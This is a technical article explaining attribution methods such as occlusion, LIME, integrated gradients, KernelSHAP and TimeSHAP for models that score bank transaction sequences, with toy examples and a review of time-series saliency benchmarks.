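# Explaining time-series models: attributing a prediction to the events in a transaction sequence

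## Transaction sequences, the models that read them and the basic attribution methods

Banks and card networks use statistical models to score payments, accounts and loan applications for the probability of outcomes such as fraud or default. Many of these models use a customer's dated history, not only the latest record. When such a model returns a high score, someone usually wants to know which parts of the history produced it, and attribution methods are the standard tools for finding out. Researchers developed the common methods on images, text and tables, but a bank history differs from all of these in ways that affect what the methods compute.

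### Events, and what lies between them

An *event* is one dated record with several features, such as a payment with its amount and merchant, a login with its device, or a password change. A *transaction sequence* is the list of events for one customer, card or account, in time order and with uneven gaps between them. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models of such data, writes the sequence as pairs (x₁, t₁), (x₂, t₂), …, (xₙ, tₙ), where tⱼ is the time of event j and xⱼ holds its numerical and categorical features.

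In *TransactionGPT* (2025), a model from Visa's research group, a card transaction has 10 to 20 basic fields, including the time since the previous transaction. Most of the fields are categorical, and the merchant field can take millions of values. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) use only an amount, a date and a free-text description for their model at the digital bank Nubank.

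Customers' transaction histories differ in length, and the twelfth event in one has no particular relation to the twelfth in another. A loan table, by contrast, has the same columns for every applicant, and their order doesn't matter. An image is a fixed grid of pixels that all measure the same kind of thing and usually resemble their neighbours. A regularly sampled series, such as a temperature taken every minute, is closer to a transaction history, but it contains only numbers and its time steps are equal.

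The gaps between unevenly spaced events can be filled in for some kinds of data, but not for card payments. A patient whose heart rate is 80 at ten o'clock and 90 at eleven had some heart rate at half past ten, probably in between, because the readings sample a continuous process. Card payments have no such process behind them, so a customer who buys a coffee for €4 at nine and a flight for €900 at noon did not also pay €452 at half past ten to some intermediate type of merchant. Osin and colleagues make the same distinction in their software, which replaces a missing value with the last reading in hospital records and with a constant in bank records. The distinction matters for explanation because several attribution methods build inputs that lie between a real input and a blank one.

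### From a history to one score

Braithwaite and colleagues write that in most production credit systems, engineers summarize the transaction history in columns, such as the number of payments in the last 30 days, so the model never receives the sequence itself. The engineers then train a conventional model on the resulting table, typically gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees).

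Sequence models skip the compression. Osin and colleagues describe a structure that most of them share. One block turns each event into a vector of numbers, and an encoder turns those vectors into new ones that also reflect the surrounding events. A pooling step then takes either the last vector or the average of them all, and a final layer converts it into a score.

In a recurrent network, the encoder goes through the events one at a time. It carries a *hidden state*, a vector that serves as a running summary of past events, and updates it at every step:

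hⱼ = R(hⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

Here R is the function the network learns in training. The usual variants, LSTM and GRU, add gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each update. When the score is computed from the last state, the latest event is a direct input to that state, while earlier events affect the score only through what remains of them in the hidden state.

A transformer takes in all the event vectors at once. For each event, an operation called attention computes weights over the other events and adds up their vectors in those proportions. The model repeats this over several layers. A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the model needs another source of information about order. Designers often add a code for each position. Braithwaite and colleagues omit these codes and rely on a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on earlier ones. Previous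 research had found that networks can learn position from the mask alone. Date fields also carry information about order. In the Nubank model, a small network computes the score from the vector at the final position, the only one that can draw on the full history.

Models vary widely in how much history they read. *ID2Pattern* (2026), a study of transaction risk, compares against a GRU from an IBM fraud project that classifies each payment from six events. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) takes up to 512 events, more than two years of history for most cardholders. Large institutions now train transformers on raw histories. *CADENCE* (2026) lists work at Visa, Nubank and Featurespace, along with PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users.

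### Attribution, baselines and a toy model

An *attribution* is a number that shows how much a part of the input raised or lowered the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a *baseline*, the value that replaces a part when a method treats it as absent. They reason that blaming a cause always involves a comparison with its absence. For object recognition, they suggest a black image as the neutral baseline. A bank history has no obvious equivalent. One can delete an event, overwrite it with zeros, or replace it with an average event, but an average of merchant codes does not correspond to any real merchant.

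One also has to choose which parts of the transaction history to score. The history is a grid with a row for each event and a column for each feature. *Event-level* attribution scores a whole event, *feature-level* attribution scores one feature across all events, and *cell-level* attribution scores one feature of one event, such as the amount of last Tuesday's transfer.

A toy model makes the methods easy to compare. A customer changes a password (P), logs in (L) and makes a transfer (T), in that order. The model returns 0.9 if P comes before T and 0.1 otherwise. This rule resembles, in simpler form, the enrollment-login-transaction pattern that *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) describes in account takeover fraud. An "absent" event is removed from the list, and the others stay in order. The full history scores 0.9 and the empty one 0.1, which leaves a difference of 0.8 to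 explain. Of the eight possible subsets of events, only {P, T} and {P, L, T} score 0.9.

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion is the simplest *perturbation method*, meaning a method that changes or removes parts of the input and records how the output moves. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. For part i the attribution is

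φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i set to the baseline)

In the toy model, removing P or T lowers the score by 0.8, and removing L doesn't change it. These effects add up to 1.6, twice the difference they should explain, because that difference depends on having both P and T, so removing either one eliminates all of it. The opposite error occurs when either of two events is enough for a high score. Removing just one then changes nothing, so both get zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) add in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the occlusion estimate is biased unless the covered part is independent of the rest.

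LIME looks at many removals at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input by a list z of ones and zeros, one for each part, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. They draw random lists, build the corresponding altered inputs, run the model on each, and fit a simple linear formula g to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs close to the original:

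minimise Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and Ω penalises formulas with too many terms. The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the attributions.

The user chooses the width σ, and this choice affects the coefficients. Take the toy model without the penalty. If all eight subsets count equally, the fitted coefficients are 0.4, 0 and 0.4 for P, L and T, but the formula then predicts 0.7 for the full history, where the model returns 0.9. If only the full history and the three histories with one event missing count, the coefficients are 0.8, 0 and 0.8, the same as the occlusion values. For the baseline, LIME greys out patches of an image and drops words from a text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that filling in a fixed value in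 this way amounts to assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear.

### Integrated gradients

A *gradient method* uses the slope of the output with respect to each input value. The slope alone can mislead when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Similarly, an input that drove a fraud score close to its ceiling can look irrelevant because a small change to that input now barely affects the score.

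Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by adding up slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the user can check the result by summing them.

The toy rule is a step function with no useful slope, so we replace it with a smooth version, f = 0.1 + 0.8 · p · t, where p and t run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). With an empty history as the baseline, integrated gradients gives 0.4 to P, 0 to L and 0.4 to T. If the baseline is instead a customer who has already changed the password, p starts at 1, and the same model and history give 0 to P and the whole 0.8 to T. Both results are correct, because the first compares the customer with an inactive account and the second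 with an account that had a password change but no transfer.

The method takes no account of dependence between inputs, though it does not assume they are independent. It moves every input from its baseline to its actual value at the same rate, and the points along the way may not resemble real data. For a categorical field, the path runs through the vectors that represent the codes, so points on it may lie between the vector for "supermarket" and a baseline that represents no category. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero vector as the baseline for text and acknowledge that it is not a valid input. The calculation also requires access to the model's gradients, which an outside supplier may not have. Bento and colleagues, at the fraud detection company Feedzai, ruled out gradient methods partly because they sometimes had access to a client's model only through an interface that returns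 predictions.

### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to a score, it is a part's average contribution over all orders in which the parts could be added to the input. Write v(S) for the score when only the parts in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

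where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out part i, and d is the number of parts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Three events allow six orders of adding. Each row below shows how much the score rises as each event joins.

| Order of adding | P | L | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, L, T | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| P, T, L | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| L, P, T | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
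| L, T, P | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| T, P, L | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| T, L, P | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The rows differ only in which event the calculation puts back first, not in the history they describe. The password change precedes the transfer in time in every row that contains both. Whichever of P and T is put back second completes the pair and is credited with the 0.8.

A shorter derivation uses the four rules that uniquely determine the Shapley value: the attributions add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the score gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each model. L never changes the score, so it gets zero. P and T are interchangeable in terms of presence and absence, so they split the 0.8 equally and get 0.4 each.

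The difficulty is cost. An exact calculation needs the score of all 2^d subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 parts, and a card history can have hundreds of events. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME, without the penalty, and replaces LIME's closeness weights with

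π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of parts present and C(d, k) the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at both. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients over all subsets are the Shapley values. In the toy model each of the six remaining subsets gets a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.4, 0 and 0.4.

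A real model cannot run on half an input, so v(S) still has to be defined for it. By default, KernelSHAP fills in the absent parts from reference data without regard to the parts present, as if the two were independent. Another method averages only over histories that fit the parts present. The two methods agree only when the parts are independent, and researchers dispute which is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the first because the second confuses association with influence. For example, if customers who change a password nearly always log in afterwards, then seeing a login makes a password change more likely, and the second method can give L credit even when the model ignores logins. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had risk management in mind, object that the first method tests the model on combinations that never occur. Janzing's side seems to have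 the better case for explaining what a model does, but the objection is serious for bank histories because their events depend so strongly on one another.

Methods often disagree because so many choices are open. The survey cites a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Who asks, and for what

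Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a prediction from trust in a model, and people at a bank need explanations for much the same two purposes. A fraud analyst deciding whether to block a payment needs to know which events triggered that one alert, in terms that can be checked against the account. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that a doctor may struggle to reason about "timestep 47", and the same is true of an analyst.

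A model validator, at the bank or a regulator, checks whether the model relies on the right things across thousands of cases. At Feedzai, high attributions to clients' age pointed to a disparity that an audit later confirmed. Validators depend on *faithfulness*, the match between an attribution and what the model relied on, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse for them than no explanation.

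A refused applicant wants to know what in the history counted against the application and what would have had to be different for it to be approved. The second question calls for a *counterfactual explanation*, a changed version of the input that would have led to a different prediction. Attributions are a poor substitute because an event's attribution can differ from the effect of removing it. In the toy model, the password change P has a Shapley value of 0.4, but removing it would have lowered the score by 0.8.

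### Where a sequence can defeat the methods

KernelSHAP takes one row of features as input. The obvious way to apply it to a recurrent model is to alter the features of the latest event and leave the hidden state unchanged. The transfer, as the latest event, then gets all the credit, even though the score also depends on the earlier password change. Bento and colleagues found that an earlier study of intensive care patients used this approach. This raises the questions of how much of a real fraud score comes from past events and whether a method can attribute that share to individual events.

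Attribution methods from image analysis treat the grid of events and features as an image and score each cell like a pixel. Both axes of an image are spatial, but a transaction history has time on one axis and a set of unlike quantities on the other. A method might find the right moment but spread the credit over every feature recorded then, which raises the question of whether these methods can identify which feature mattered as well as when.

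Removing events also creates *unrealistic inputs*, sequences unlike any in the training data, so the model's output on them may mean little. Deleting L from the toy history leaves a transfer following a password change with no login between them, which a real bank may never have recorded. If each event also stores the time since the previous one, as in *TransactionGPT*, the transfer's gap is still measured from the deleted login. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that mixtures of input and baseline could distort Shapley attributions. Does this distortion occur in practice, and does deleting an event do less harm than averaging it?

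Order is the hardest to capture. LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP represent an input by which of its parts are present, and Ribeiro and colleagues warned that such a representation cannot explain some model behaviour. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" does not rely on any particular patch. Order raises the same problem. Suppose a second toy model returns 0.9 whenever P and T both occur, in either order. On the history P, L, T, it has the same Shapley values as the first model (0.4, 0 and 0.4), and only a reversed history would distinguish them. How much this matters to a bank depends on how much its models use order.

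## A synthetic benchmark where image-style saliency maps failed on time series

A saliency map is a cell-level attribution drawn as a heat map. Researchers developed these maps for photographs, where anyone can see whether the bright patch lies on the dog or on the grass behind it. On a grid of numbers over time, nobody can tell by eye which cells a model used. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues therefore built data with known informative cells, trained models on it and compared the maps with those cells. Most of the maps matched them poorly.

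### Seventy datasets with a known answer

Each sample is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. The researchers filled each grid with background noise and chose a block of cells to carry the signal. In most datasets, they added 1 to every cell in the block for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. A model then had to learn to tell the classes apart.

They used ten layouts. In four, the block either sits in the middle of the grid or moves from sample to sample, and it covers more than 35% of the cells in one version and less than 10% in another. Four more imitate anomalies, with less than 5% of the cells informative. The signal in these covers either most features for a short time or a few features for most of the time, and each type has a fixed and a moving version. In the last two layouts, the class depends on the signal's position, either in time or among the features,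 and not on its value. Each layout came with seven kinds of background, including independent Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before, for a total of 70 datasets. As an extra test, the researchers treated the handwritten digits of MNIST as time series, with one axis of the image as time.

The models were an LSTM, an LSTM with an added attention step, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the time axis. The ten attribution methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, occlusion and a sampled version of the Shapley value. The main results cover only models with accuracy above 95%, so a map was not poor merely because the model had learned nothing.

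### Scoring a map against the planted signal

A common test of an attribution method is to remove the top-ranked inputs and watch the model's accuracy fall. Ismail and colleagues saw two problems with it. Saliency drops roughly exponentially down the ranking, so two neighbours in the ranking can have very different scores. Removal also creates unrealistic inputs, which can hurt accuracy even if the removed cells were irrelevant. Their version of the test has four steps:

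1. Sort all cells by saliency.
2. Select cells from the top until they hold d percent of the total saliency.
3. Replace the selected cells with values from the original background process.
4. Record the accuracy, and repeat for d = 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100.

The third step is possible only because the researchers wrote the background process themselves. It reduces the problem of unrealistic inputs but doesn't quite remove it, because the training data contained no half-erased blocks.

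Accuracy alone is still ambiguous. If it holds up after masking, the selected cells may have been irrelevant, or other cells may have carried the same information. The researchers therefore also compared the selected cells with the planted block, counting each cell by its saliency R:

precision = Σ R(selected and informative) / Σ R(selected)

recall = Σ R(selected and informative) / Σ R(informative)

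Suppose four cells have saliency 4, 3, 2 and 1, and all but the second are informative. At d = 90 the first three are selected. Weighted precision is (4 + 2) / (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.67, and weighted recall is (4 + 2) / (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.86. Counting cells equally would give 0.67 for both. The weighting makes recall lenient, because missed cells have low saliency and so count for little. A map with all its saliency on one informative cell would have perfect recall, even if 800 other informative cells had none.

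The researchers summarized the results across all values of d as areas under the curves. They also computed precision and recall separately for time steps and for features. A time step counts as informative if any feature carries signal at that step, and a feature counts as informative if it carries signal at any time.

### The right time step, then nearly every feature in it

The maps did better on the time axis than on the feature axis. Methods often found the informative time steps but gave high saliency to almost every feature in them, so recall on the feature axis was very high and precision very low. On bank transactions, such a map would highlight the right payment but give its amount, merchant, currency and device about equal saliency.

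No method was clearly best. The choice of model affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. The masking test was a poor guide to map quality, since the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall.

For the LSTM, masking the most salient cells lowered accuracy no faster than masking cells at random. The same group had published a likely reason a year earlier. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the slope of the output S with respect to an early input xₜ as a chain through the hidden states:

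∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁) · … · (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

Each step further back multiplies the slope by another factor. The size of that factor depends mainly on the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its old memory the LSTM keeps. If every factor were 0.9, the slope for an input 40 steps before the end would shrink to 1.5% of its value at the end.

Their experiments placed a block early, in the middle or late in a series. With the middle block, the LSTM classified 98.6% of samples correctly, yet the overlap between its map and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The early block is weaker evidence, because the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, so a blank map may have been accurate. The researchers then added input-cell attention, which at every step gives the network a weighted mix of all inputs so far. Accuracy rose to 100% for all three positions,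 but the overlap only reached 0.10 to 0.12. The derivation concerns slopes, so it does not by itself explain why occlusion did no better on the LSTM in 2020.

### Two axes in one score

Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods conflate the time axis with the feature axis. To test this, they gave the same grids to a convolutional network (CNN) that treats them as images. The CNN's saliency was highest for cells that were informative on both axes, whereas the TCN's maps tended to highlight whole time steps. They also reshaped the MNIST digits for the TCN, as one feature over 784 steps, two features over 392, or 28 over 28. The maps were clean with one feature and hard to read with two or more.

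They left the exact mechanism as an open question, but for plain gradients part of it is visible in the algebra. In the simplest case, a sequence model first multiplies all the features of a time step by a weight matrix W, giving zₜ = W xₜ. The slope for feature i is then

∂f/∂xᵢ,ₜ = Σₖ Wₖᵢ · ∂f/∂zₖ,ₜ

All features at time t share the second factor. When the time step matters, that factor is large, and it raises the slope of every feature whose weights are not close to zero. An image CNN applies small filters to neighbouring cells, so it doesn't mix distant features in its first layer.

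This does not justify feeding payments to an image model, and the researchers warn against that reading because accuracy often suffers. The planted blocks also suit a CNN, since neighbouring rows tend to carry the signal together. The columns of a payment record have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect a filter that covers "amount" and "merchant code" to work on "currency" and "device".

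### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods were fairly good at finding time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score time and features separately and then combine the results. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any existing method R:

1. Compute the map R(X) for the original input.
2. Set all features at time t to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The sum is the time-relevance score of step t. Repeat for every step.
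3. Drop the steps whose score does not exceed a threshold α.
4. For each remaining step, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The sum is the feature-relevance score.
5. Multiply the two scores to get the final value of each cell.

In the fourth step of the published pseudocode, the comment describes masking feature i at time t, but the formula masks the feature across the whole series.

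The procedure measures how masking changes the saliency map, while occlusion measures how it changes the output. If the score is purely linear, its gradient is the same for every input, so masking never changes the map and the rescaled gradient is zero everywhere.

The paper gives these results for the TCN. The first number in each pair is the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better), and the second is the area under the accuracy curve during masking (lower is better).

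| Method | Middle block | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 / 64.90 | 0.225 / 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 / 64.00 | 0.241 / 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 / 68.30 | 0.288 / 94.05 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 / 62.20 | 0.335 / 84.00 |

Rescaling improved the plain gradient by about a fifth on the middle block and by half on the moving one, but scores stayed low. The area under the precision curve for the middle block was 0.381, while random marking would score roughly 0.35 because the block covers just over 35% of the grid. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, perhaps because the noise it adds changes the map arbitrarily.

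The procedure takes about T + T(1 − α)N runs of the underlying method for T time steps and N features, where α now stands for the share of steps that the threshold removes. The 50-by-50 grid needs 2,550 runs if the threshold removes no steps and 300 if it removes 90% of them. A card history with 512 events and 15 fields would need 8,192 runs in the first case and 1,280 in the second. With integrated gradients, each run takes dozens of gradient calculations.

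A variant that needs fewer runs scores each time step once and each feature once, for a total of T + N runs, or 527 for the card history. It then multiplies the step scores by the feature scores, which can highlight values that didn't matter. If the device mattered in Monday's login and the amount in Tuesday's transfer, the product also marks Monday's amount and Tuesday's device. The product can represent only a rectangular block without error, so the benchmark, which uses such blocks, favours this variant.

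### From planted constants to payments

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the benchmark assumes a model uses all of the planted signal and nothing else. Assuming that the model uses all of the signal causes only limited error in the scores. With independent noise, a model that averages three informative cells is right 96% of the time, and a map that marks only those three would still score well because of the saliency weighting.

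The second half is more serious. If the block covers 30 features and 30 steps, a model could add up all 50 features during those steps. The signal would contribute +900 or −900 to the sum, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 39, so the model would practically never be wrong. Because it uses every feature in those steps, a faithful map of it would look just like the maps that the benchmark counts as failures. High accuracy therefore can't show that a model ignored the noise features, and some of the apparent conflation may come from the models rather than the attribution methods. The results depend strongly on the choice of model, which fits this reading. Autocorrelation raises a similar problem, because a model can use the value just before the block to estimate the noise inside it, even though that value carries no planted signal.

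Turbé and colleagues ran their own test on synthetic data that requires the network to learn a dependence over time. They trained the models on series with up to 80% of the values replaced by noise, so that corrupted inputs would resemble the training data, and then measured how far the model's score fell as they corrupted the top-ranked points. For a bidirectional LSTM, random ranking scored 0.302, integrated gradients 0.480 and Shapley value sampling 0.554. For a transformer, the figures were 0.407, 0.929 and 0.943. KernelSHAP was slightly below random for both. Recurrent networks were again harder to explain, but saliency methods can do better than random on them. Turbé and colleagues also found that the size of an attribution was unreliable. A point with 0.1 of the total was more important than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

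Even with one feature, and so nothing to conflate, a constant shift is hard for attribution methods to locate. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted level shifts, pulses, sine waves and trends in single-variable series. On one of their networks, occlusion scored 0.30 to 0.68 for sine waves but only −0.07 to 0.10 for level shifts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suspect that the methods mark the points where the level changes and skip the stretch in between. Their results also support the doubt about masking tests, since correlations between the masking score and how well the attributions matched the planted signal ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

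The strength of the signal also matters. *ShapeX* (2025), which introduces an explanation method, reports that two earlier methods, TimeX and TimeX++, did much worse when the planted pattern was no larger than the background around it. Fraud can look similar when each payment is ordinary in size and only the combination is unusual.

Unlike payment histories, Ismail's grids also have equal time steps and purely numerical features. They have a natural baseline too, since zero lies halfway between the two classes. Order hardly matters in them, because shuffling the time steps inside a block leaves the class unchanged. The layout that comes closest to testing order makes the class depend on the signal's position in time, but a fixed position in a window is different from one event preceding another. The benchmark is a reason to distrust cell-level maps until someone has checked them on the model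 in question. It is less informative about event-level attribution, where spreading credit over the features of the right event does no harm. In a later benchmark at the bank Capital One, gradient methods were faithful on user histories.

### The same event in overlapping windows

Many models read a fixed number of recent events, so each new payment pushes the oldest event out of the window and moves every other event back by one place. If the ranking of past events changes for no good reason, an analyst who looks at two alerts an hour apart will get different explanations for the same account.

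Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, simulated such shifts with five real datasets, including electricity demand and heart recordings. They placed each single-variable series at the start, middle or end of one column in a larger four-column frame and filled the rest with random noise. Only the position and the noise differed, so a stable method should rank the points of the series in the same order each time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

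For the transformer, τ was often close to zero and never exceeded 0.32 with any of the three attribution methods. For the TCN, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.48. The LSTM's τ was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.95, but a bad map can easily be consistent, and the LSTM's maps scored well mostly because they put the importance on the last few time steps wherever the series was.

In real histories, an event's importance can legitimately change between windows, since a password change can make an earlier login more suspicious. Balestra and colleagues allow for this by comparing relative importance instead of absolute values, though new context can also change the ranking. This is not a problem in their experiment, because the added context is pure noise. In a second test, they swapped the informative column with a noise column, and the maps of the TCN and the transformer often did not shift to the informative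 column's new position. This result is harder to interpret because they trained separate models for the two versions, and these may have learned different things.

### Synthetic test suites in 2026

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use the model's behaviour to define the right answer, which addresses the weakness that Turbé's group pointed out. They trace the outline of each computer-generated bird and turn it into a series of up to 1,251 distances from the centre. To measure how much a wing matters, they remove it from the picture, trace the outline again and record how the model's output changes. The training images in the original bird dataset include birds with missing parts, so that removing a part does not produce an input unlike those used in training.

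None of the methods came close to the right answer. RISE, which repeatedly hides random stretches of the series, did best, with a similarity of 0.52 out of 1. LIME reached 0.44. KernelSHAP scored 0.007 and ranked points no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treats each time step as an independent feature, and add that their small reference set may have contributed. Turbé's group also got poor results with KernelSHAP. Grouping neighbouring time steps before computing Shapley values may help.

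The suite is itself biased because it removes one part at a time, which is the same calculation as occlusion. It therefore makes the same errors when parts are redundant, and it probably favours methods like RISE that also hide whole stretches. The classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.63. The series have only one variable and the time-series test included no gradient methods, so the benchmark doesn't test the conflation of time and features.

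Baer (2026) provides a tool for that retest in *xaitimesynth*, a software package that plants signals in chosen features of a multivariate series, records their locations and scores attributions against them. He warns that a model may ignore the planted signal and instead use an unintended side effect of the data generation, such as a difference in overall variance between the classes. The package standardizes the older method of adding a pattern to a background series, and its series still use regular time steps.

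## Feedzai's account takeover model: TimeSHAP and the scoring of past events

In account takeover fraud, a criminal gets into someone else's bank account and moves money out. Feedzai trained a recurrent network to catch such transfers, and Bento and colleagues developed TimeSHAP to find out which events in an account's history led to an alert. The data include real fraud and mixed data types, which the synthetic benchmarks lack, but there is no known correct answer to check the attributions against.

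The data consist of about 20 million events. Roughly 70% are logins, 20% are transactions and 10% are enrollments, Feedzai's term for changes such as a new password or a login from a new device. The model converts categorical fields into vectors, passes the events through a GRU and feeds the result to a small classifier. It scores only transactions. On the validation data it caught 84.3% of the fraud while flagging 1% of legitimate transactions, and on the test data it caught 79.9% while flagging 0.89%.

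### Why a row-based method gives the past no credit

A recurrent model computes its score from the features of the current transaction, xₗ, and the hidden state hₗ₋₁. Applied to xₗ alone, KernelSHAP replaces only those features with baseline values b, so the attributions add up to

Σ φᵢ = f(xₗ, hₗ₋₁) − f(b, hₗ₋₁)

The same hidden state appears in both terms, so the past's own contribution cancels out. That contribution remains in the starting value f(b, hₗ₋₁), which the method does not explain. Anything the past contributes in combination with the current event is attributed to the current event. In the toy model with a password change, a login and a transfer, the transfer's features share the full 0.8. If the customer had never changed the password, an identical transfer would get 0, and the password would appear in neither explanation.

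Bento and colleagues consider three remedies. One is to keep the hidden state frozen and explain only which features of this transaction mattered, given its past. Another is to treat the hidden state as one extra feature and replace it as a block. In the toy model, the past and the transfer would then get 0.4 each, but an analyst still wouldn't know whether the password change or the login mattered. This remedy also requires access to the hidden state, which a client's prediction interface may not provide.

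TimeSHAP uses the third remedy. It alters events anywhere in the raw sequence and reruns the model from the start, which changes the hidden state along with the events. It needs only a way to submit sequences and read scores, so in principle it also works on models that have no hidden state.

### Switching events and features off

TimeSHAP writes the history as a matrix X with d rows for the features and l columns for the events. A second matrix B of the same size holds the baseline. Every column of B is the same "average event", which contains the mean of each feature in the training data. A list z of ones and zeros records which parts are switched on, and D_z is the diagonal matrix with z on its diagonal. For event-level attribution the altered input is

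h_event(z) = X D_z + B (I − D_z)

and for feature-level attribution it is

h_feature(z) = D_z X + (I − D_z) B

Multiplying on the right switches columns on or off, and multiplying on the left does the same for rows. Suppose the toy history has amounts of 0, 0 and 900 and new-device flags of 1, 0 and 0. The average event has an amount of 60 and a flag of 0.1. Switching off the transfer changes its column from (900, 0) to (60, 0.1). Switching off the amount sets all three amounts to 60 and leaves the flags unchanged.

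The rest of TimeSHAP is KernelSHAP, run on a sample of coalitions (sets of input parts that keep their actual values). The event attributions and the feature attributions each add up to f(X) − f(B), the actual score minus the score of a history made up entirely of average events.

### Pruning the distant past

The median history in Feedzai's sample has 138.5 events. With 139 events there are 2¹³⁹ coalitions, or about 7 × 10⁴¹, and the 32,000 that Feedzai sampled are roughly 10⁻³⁶ percent of them. Bento and colleagues therefore merge old events into one block before they compute the attributions:

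1. Put the latest event in a recent block and all earlier events in an old block.
2. Compute the exact Shapley value w of the old block.
3. If |w| is below a tolerance η, stop and treat the old block as a single part from then on.
4. Otherwise move the newest event of the old block into the recent block and go back to step 2.

With only two parts, the exact value is

w = ½ [f(X) − f(X with the old block off)] + ½ [f(X with the recent block off) − f(B)]

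Evaluating each split takes four runs of the model, two of which are the same for every split, so the number of runs in the search grows only in proportion to the length of the history. The old events stay in the explanation but share one score.

To choose the tolerance, the researchers ran TimeSHAP ten times at each setting on 1,000 randomly chosen sequences with a fraud alert. The relative standard deviation in the last column is the spread of the attributions over the ten runs divided by their mean.

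| Tolerance η | Median events to explain | Longest | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They settled on 0.025. The median history then has 14 parts and 16,384 coalitions, few enough to try them all.

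Repeat runs still vary a good deal at this setting. A relative standard deviation of 0.98 means an attribution's standard deviation is about as large as its average, so an event with an average of 0.10 could easily get 0.02 in one run and 0.18 in the next. Exact values don't vary between runs, so the variation must come from the 42% of histories that were still too long to compute exactly. But dividing by the mean inflates the figure for events with attributions near zero, and the few events that matter most to an analyst are probably steadier. A bank that shows these numbers to analysts could run the method several times per alert and display the spread.

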